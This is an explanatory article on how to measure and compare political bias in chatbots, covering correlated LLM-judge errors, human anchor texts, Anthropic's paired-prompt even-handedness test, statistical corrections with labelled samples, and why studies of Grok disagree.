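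Some models' answers appear to be harder to score than others. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.79 on answers from seven open-weight models, but at only 0.44 to 0.62 on answers from three closed models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The human check covered only the open-weight models, so its correlation of 0.85 may not hold for closed models, the kind most people use. The lower agreement is a strong reason to label some of the closed models' answers by hand, though it doesn't prove that the judges' scores are skewed in one direction.

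A scorer that fails this test isn't always useless, because a tester with enough labels can correct for the error statistically.

### A second scorer of a different kind

Finally, the tester scores all the answers again with another method and checks whether the conclusion holds. Adding more LLM judges is the easiest way to do this, but it provides less new information than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families a task with three possible labels, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives:

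effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and at that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time; unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare if their errors had been independent. Judging political lean is a different task, but judges that place the political centre at the same point would also make correlated errors.

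A scorer of another type, such as a trained classifier or a count of partisan phrases, is more likely to make different mistakes, but its errors still may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another type of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated too. A classifier trained on an LLM judge's labels would be an especially poor choice, because it would learn the judge's slant.

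The two scorers needn't give identical numbers, but any result the tester publishes should appear with both. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of three judges alone, and each time contested wording shifted the answers of all ten models. But the share of answer pairs that switched sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open-weight models, depending on the judge. A report can therefore safely say that wording shifted the answers, but it should name the judge when it gives the share that switched sides.

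When two scorers disagree about which chatbot is further left, people should read the answers on which the scores differ most. These answers can reveal faults, such as a scorer mistaking a quotation for the chatbot's own view. The tester should keep them out of the sample used to estimate accuracy, because they are harder to score than typical answers and would make both scorers look less accurate than they are.

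## Comparing chatbots with an imperfect scorer

A scorer that fails some of these tests can still support a comparison if its errors cancel. Suppose it places every text 0.20 too far left, and it gives chatbot A an average score of −0.30 and chatbot B an average of −0.10. The true averages are −0.10 and +0.10. Both scores are wrong, and B's has the wrong sign, but the gap of 0.20 between the chatbots is correct. Several study designs rely on this kind of subtraction, but they subtract different things, so different errors remain.

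### Human articles as anchors

In 2024, Trhlik and Stenetorp compared articles by language models with articles by journalists. They started with 2,100 news articles that came with journalists' summaries, 300 each on politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and sport. Nine language models received every summary three times, with a request for a news article, a left-wing news article or a right-wing one. This produced 2,100 × 9 × 3 = 56,700 generated articles. Each original served as an anchor text, a human-written text on the same matter:

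shift = signed score of the generated article − signed score of the human article

If the original scores −0.10 and the generated article −0.35, the shift is −0.25, or 0.25 to the left. A scorer that puts every text 0.20 too far left lowers both scores by the same amount, so the shift doesn't change. As a further precaution, the researchers averaged the shifts from their two trained classifiers, which had erred in opposite directions on test articles.

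On average, the generated articles were further left than the originals, even when the prompt named no side. The shift was slight for models trained only to continue text and clear for most models trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 moved furthest left, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. When asked for right-wing news, most models wrote articles that were no further right than the centre. Scores from LLM judges showed broadly the same pattern. All nine models are now obsolete, so the study's design matters more than its results.

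Subtraction doesn't remove differential error:

measured shift = true shift + (scorer's error on generated text − scorer's error on human text)

If the scorer's error is −0.10 on human articles and −0.25 on generated ones, a model that reproduces the original's politics exactly will show a shift of −0.15. A gap like this between the two errors is plausible here. The classifiers process at most 512 tokens, or about 2,000 characters. Generated articles averaged 1,808 characters, so all or most of their text usually fit within that limit, but the originals ran up to 8,000 characters. The classifiers were also trained on human-written news, which differs in style from the models' writing.

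Trhlik and Stenetorp included sport as a control because a shift in ordinary match reports would probably reflect style. When the prompts asked for left-wing news, the LLM judges found the largest leftward shift in the sport articles. This pattern was much less clear with the trained classifiers, so the size of a shift depended on the kind of scorer even after the subtraction.

The original articles used as anchors may not be neutral. Suppose 70% of them score −0.40 and 30% score +0.40, for an average of −0.16. A model that writes only neutral articles would show a shift of +0.16 and appear to lean right. With the opposite mix of newspapers, it would appear to lean left.

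Anchors also can't improve a ranking of chatbots that all receive the same prompts, because the human score drops out:

(A − human) − (B − human) = A − B

Any error that differs between A and B remains. Anchors are useful for a different claim, that a chatbot writes further left or right than a particular group of journalists.

### One chatbot under two settings

Comparing a chatbot with itself removes most differences in style. The Algorithms+Elections Project did this when it studied ChatGPT's memory between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterms. The 160 users lived in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each user's own account to ask questions such as where the candidates stood on corporate corruption or whom to vote for. It asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

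Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the four answers together, in random order, without knowing which had been written using memory. A judge with a slant will tend to misjudge all four answers in the same direction, so most of the slant should cancel when the answers are compared.

The repeats are necessary because ChatGPT answers differently each time. Suppose its two answers with memory get scores of −1.0 and −0.5, and its two answers without memory get 0 and +0.5. Answers with memory then differ from answers without it by 1.0 point on average. But two answers from the same setting also differ by 0.5, so only the remaining 0.5 is due to memory.

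Measured this way, memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the gap, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. The shift towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations, roughly the same as moving one answer in 12 by a full point. Some answers changed far more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. The researchers call these results preliminary.

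The judges may not have been completely blind. An answer that draws on memory might mention the user's job or town, and a judge could infer the user's politics from that. The researchers removed sensitive details, but probably not every hint.

The design also can't show whether ChatGPT leans left or right overall, because subtracting one setting from the other removes any lean ChatGPT has in both, along with the judges' slant.

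### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic gives a chatbot requests from opposite political sides and compares its answers. A chatbot that writes briefly will do so for both sides, so its brevity doesn't count against it. The November 2025 version of the test has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

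Pairing doesn't cancel the grader's slant. A grader that rates liberal arguments as more convincing may mark a fair pair as unequal, or miss that the liberal essay is the weaker one. The percentage also doesn't show which side a chatbot favours. Two chatbots can both score 95% even if one favours the left in all of its failures and the other favours each side in half of them.

As a check, Anthropic had other models grade some of the pairs. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Anthropic contrasts this with 85% agreement in a similar evaluation with human graders. That figure appears to be how often people agreed with each other, and the post gives no figure for how often the automated grader agreed with people.

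Raw agreement also looks high when most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. With those pass rates, 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.56.

The two graders' disagreement also varied by chatbot. In the 250-prompt test covered in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer politely avoided the request or one side got a clearly stronger essay. This is differential error, since changing the grader matters more for a chatbot that often gives evasive answers. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to the published criteria, which require similar depth and evidence, so Llama 4's low score may well be fair.

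The chatbots also differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer adds before every conversation. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with theirs, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions on political balance. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's 89% may not describe ChatGPT as people use it.

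Anthropic's later models have scored higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The latest figure, from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026), is 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result.

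A drop in the share of unequal pairs from about 5% to 1% would be a large improvement if the prompts and grader stayed the same. If the grader changed, that change could account for the entire drop.

The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own test of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with 36 pairs. Two judges from other companies rated 34 to 36 of each model's pairs even-handed. The margins of error range from 82% to 100%, so the test can't distinguish a chatbot that is even-handed 99% of the time from one that is even-handed 90% of the time. A proper check of the 99% figure could start from Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a public repository that describes how the company built and graded the original test.

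### Reversing known errors

When errors don't cancel, a tester who knows their size can sometimes work backwards. The invented three-class scorer that made two balanced chatbots look left-wing gives the label "left" to 80% of left-wing answers, 30% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. It labelled 36% of chatbot A's answers left, which gives an equation for the true shares L, C and R:

0.80L + 0.30C + 0.10R = 0.36

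The 45% of answers labelled centre and the 19% labelled right give two more:

0.15L + 0.60C + 0.30R = 0.45

0.05L + 0.10C + 0.60R = 0.19

Since the shares add up to one, C equals 1 − L − R. Substituting this turns the first equation into 0.50L − 0.20R = 0.06 and the third into −0.05L + 0.50R = 0.09. Solving these gives L = 0.20 and R = 0.20, so C = 0.60. This correction, which statisticians call inverting the confusion matrix, recovers A's true 20/60/20 split and returns its net score from −0.17 to zero.

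The result is exact only because the error rates are correct. Suppose the tester measured them on news and found that the scorer labels 30% of centrist text left and 60% centre, but for A's centrist answers the rates are 40% and 50%. The scorer would then label 42% of all A's answers left, 39% centre and 19% right. Correcting these figures with the error rates from news would give estimated shares of about 32% left, 46% centre and 21% right, and a net score of −0.11. That is better than the uncorrected −0.23, but A would still appear to lean left.

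A weak scorer causes a different problem. Take one with two classes that labels 55% of left-wing texts "left" and 45% of right-wing texts "left". The true left share is then:

(scored left share − 0.45) / 0.10

Dividing by 0.10 multiplies every error by ten, so a sampling error of two percentage points in the scored share becomes 20 points in the corrected share.

The equations can also have impossible solutions. The three-class scorer labels on average at least 5% of any collection "right", whatever the true mix. If, by chance, only 3% of a small sample gets that label, at least one of the corrected shares will be negative. A tester who gets a negative share should suspect the error rates or the sample size rather than simply round the share up to zero.

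A tester can solve the first problem by measuring the scorer's error rates on labelled answers from each chatbot, but the same labels allow a simpler correction.

### Correcting with a labelled sample

Suppose a better scorer gives a chatbot's 5,000 answers an average of −0.17. People label a random 200 of them, and their labels are on average 0.16 further right than the scorer's. The tester adds that gap to the scorer's average:

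corrected average = −0.17 + 0.16 = −0.01

The gap varies from answer to answer. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × 0.5 / √200 = 0.07

The corrected average is therefore within about 0.07 of the average score people would have given all 5,000 answers. Treating the 5,000 answers as a sample from a larger set of possible answers adds almost nothing to this margin. Unlike the confusion matrix, this method doesn't require assuming that the scorer makes the same errors on chatbot answers as on news, because its labels are for chatbot answers.

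Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method in *Prediction-powered inference*. The method remains valid even when the scorer is badly slanted, but how much the scorer helps depends on its quality. If people would label a chatbot's answers 20% left, 60% centre and 20% right, those labels have a standard deviation of 0.63. The 200 human labels alone would then give a margin of 0.09. The scorer in this example reduces that to 0.07, which would otherwise take roughly 100 extra human labels.

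With the error rates of the three-class scorer above, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.65, and the margin would be no smaller with the scorer's 5,000 scores than with the 200 human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives an uninformative scorer less weight so that it doesn't make the result less precise.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) reached a related method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They showed that even scorers with 80% to 90% accuracy can produce seriously biased results when researchers treat their labels as correct. Their solution, design-based supervised learning, lets testers label some kinds of answers more often than others if they record each answer's chance of selection. Every answer that people labelled gets an adjusted score:

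adjusted score = scorer's score + (human label − scorer's score) / chance of selection

Answers that the tester doesn't label keep the scorer's score. If the tester labels 20% of refusals and 4% of other answers, they multiply the gap between the label and the scorer's score by five for each labeled refusal and by 25 for each other labeled answer. This makes both groups count in proportion to their share of all answers. The tester can also use the adjusted scores in more complex analyses, such as a test of whether a chatbot's lean depends on the topic.

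Both methods fail if the tester doesn't know how the labelled answers were chosen, for example when annotators pick the ones that look interesting. They also can't correct a slant in the human labels. A corrected average of −0.01 is close to neutral by the panel's standard, and a panel with a different idea of the centre would produce a different number.

A comparison needs a separate correction for each chatbot, because a shared one would not remove differences in the scorer's error between chatbots. With 200 labels for each of two chatbots, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.10.

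### Why studies disagree about Grok

Grok shows how far apart published results can be.

| Study | What Grok had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Write policy advice and comments on politicians, and take quizzes | Second least biased of 20 models, with a moderate left lean |
| Brookings | Take two political quizzes | Further right than before on one, "establishment liberal" on the other |
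| Anthropic | Respond to mirrored requests | Even-handed on 96% of pairs |
| Washington Post | Answer 30 questions in up to 30 words each | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write Swedish political texts | Mildly against a third legal gender, which the other models favoured on average |
| Barmettler | Vote in 48 Swiss referendums | Three yes votes |

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different model versions. Rozado tested Grok Beta, and Anthropic tested Grok 4, a later model. Brookings saw Grok move to the right on a quiz it had taken before, which suggests that the model itself changed. But a version change can't explain why two quizzes placed the same version of Grok differently.

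The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. In the Swedish study, Grok might have stood out less on topics other than gender and migration. Testers also rarely choose topics in proportion to what people ask. Anthropic gave all its pairs equal weight and acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. When Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations in 2026, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, so a test made up mostly of such requests would measure answers that few people see. Users more often asked for help in forming their own view, such as by asking where candidates stood.

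The response format can change the result even when the questions stay the same. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass, a quiz with 62 statements, to eight open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. They used 300 combinations of instruction wording, language, answer format and other details. The first three all had a significant effect on a model's position on the compass, as did making the model explain its reasoning before it chose an answer. They didn't test Grok, but its yes-or-no votes, 30-word answers and full essays probably differ for similar reasons.

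Finally, the studies measured different things. A chatbot can treat mirrored requests equally and still lean politically when it answers neutral questions, so Grok's scores of 96% from Anthropic and 40% from the Washington Post are compatible.

A tester can separate these causes by changing one at a time. If the tester saves one version's answers to one set of questions and scores them with several methods, any disagreement comes from the methods. The tester can then ask the same version the same questions in another format, and afterwards repeat the original test on a newer version. None of the six studies does all of this, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement about Grok comes from each cause.

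### Rozado's combined ranking

Rozado tried to reduce the dependence on any single method by combining four. He compared the models' phrases with those of politicians in Congress, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label the lean of their policy recommendations. The same model rated how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. He also gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each. He then standardised the four results and averaged them:

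standardised score = (model's score − average of all models) / standard deviation of all models

Together, the four methods are good evidence of the direction of the bias. All four placed the conversational models left of centre on average, and a quiz and a phrase count are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But the methods aren't fully independent, because GPT-4o mini produced two of the four measures. A slant in its judgements would affect half of the composite.

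The phrase count may also be slanted. Leftwing GPT, which Rozado had trained to lean left, used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while Rightwing GPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democrats' typical phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. If so, neutral text would score left of zero.

The ranking is less secure than the overall direction because standardising gives small differences on one measure as much influence as large differences on another. Take three invented chatbots and two measures:

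| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | −0.30 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Chatbot Y | −0.32 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Chatbot Z | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |

X and Z differ by 0.04 on the first measure and by 0.60 on the second, but standardising makes these gaps equal and opposite. All three chatbots tie with a composite score of zero. This score means that they match the group's average, which isn't neutral because all three lean left on average. Adding a fourth chatbot could change all three scores.

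Equal weights are at least simple. For his own composite, Chen set the weights by "perceived importance", with 45% for partisanship, 25% for the strength of positive or negative tone, 25% for straying from the question and 5% for lack of objectivity. Consider an answer about a war that favours no ideology, with a tone of −0.6, a relevance of 0.7 and an objectivity of 0.9:

0.45 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.23

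Claude Opus had an average bias score of about 0.24 in Chen's study. An answer with no political lean could therefore score almost the same just for describing a war in grim terms. Rozado's composite is better because all four of its parts at least concern political lean.

Averaging the four measures can also hide useful disagreements. Base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions, scored near the centre on the quizzes but mildly left on the other measures. Rozado suspects that their incoherent answers made the quiz results unreliable. Later work by Debevc and colleagues supports this by showing that random answers to the Political Compass average out at the exact centre. The quiz result should count for less in such a case, but a simple average gives it a quarter of the weight.

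Companies use such rankings to defend themselves. In a 2025 statement, Anthropic cited Rozado's study, which the conservative Manhattan Institute published, as evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less biased than most major rivals' models. The model ranked sixth of 20. Models from Google, xAI, Mistral and Meta ranked above it, but other models from three of those companies ranked below it. Google's models took first place and the last two. Several of the top places went to small models that few people use. A comparison of companies therefore depends on which model represents each one.

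Rozado acknowledges that another mix of methods might produce a different ranking. Publishing the four rankings separately, and recalculating the composite with each method left out in turn, would show which chatbots' ranks are stable.

### What to disclose and what to claim

A published comparison should give readers enough detail to repeat it and to judge which errors could have produced the result:

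- the exact model versions, the dates of the test, and any system prompts or memory settings
- whether the answers came from the public app or from the programming interface, since the Algorithms+Elections Project warns that the two can differ substantially
- all the questions, the number of answers to each, and the number of refusals
- the scorer's version and instructions, and its mean signed error for each chatbot
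- who labelled the sample, how the tester chose it, and how well the labellers agreed
- the scores before and after any correction, with margins of error.

The design also limits what the tester can claim. The claim may be a shift, meaning that a chatbot's answers differ from a baseline such as human articles or its own earlier answers. It may also be a ranking of several chatbots, or one chatbot's distance from neutral, which requires a scale where zero means neutral.

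| Design | Shift | Ranking | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected averages | Only if the scorer's error stays constant | Only if the error is the same for every chatbot | No |
| Human anchor texts | Yes, if the scorer treats human and generated text alike | No better than uncorrected averages | Only if a balanced panel finds the anchors neutral |
| One chatbot, two settings | Yes | No | No |
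| Paired prompts | In even-handedness, with the same prompts and grader | In even-handedness, if the grader treats all chatbots alike | No, because equal treatment isn't the same as a neutral lean |
| Averages corrected with human labels | Yes, beyond the margin of error | Yes, beyond the margin of error | Yes, by the panel's idea of neutral |
| Standardised composite | No, because the scores depend on the other models | Yes, for that mix of measures | No |

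For example, a tester with the corrected average of −0.01 could write that the chatbot's answers to the listed questions averaged between −0.08 and +0.06, as judged by a named panel. Calling the chatbot unbiased would go too far, because answers that lean in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.
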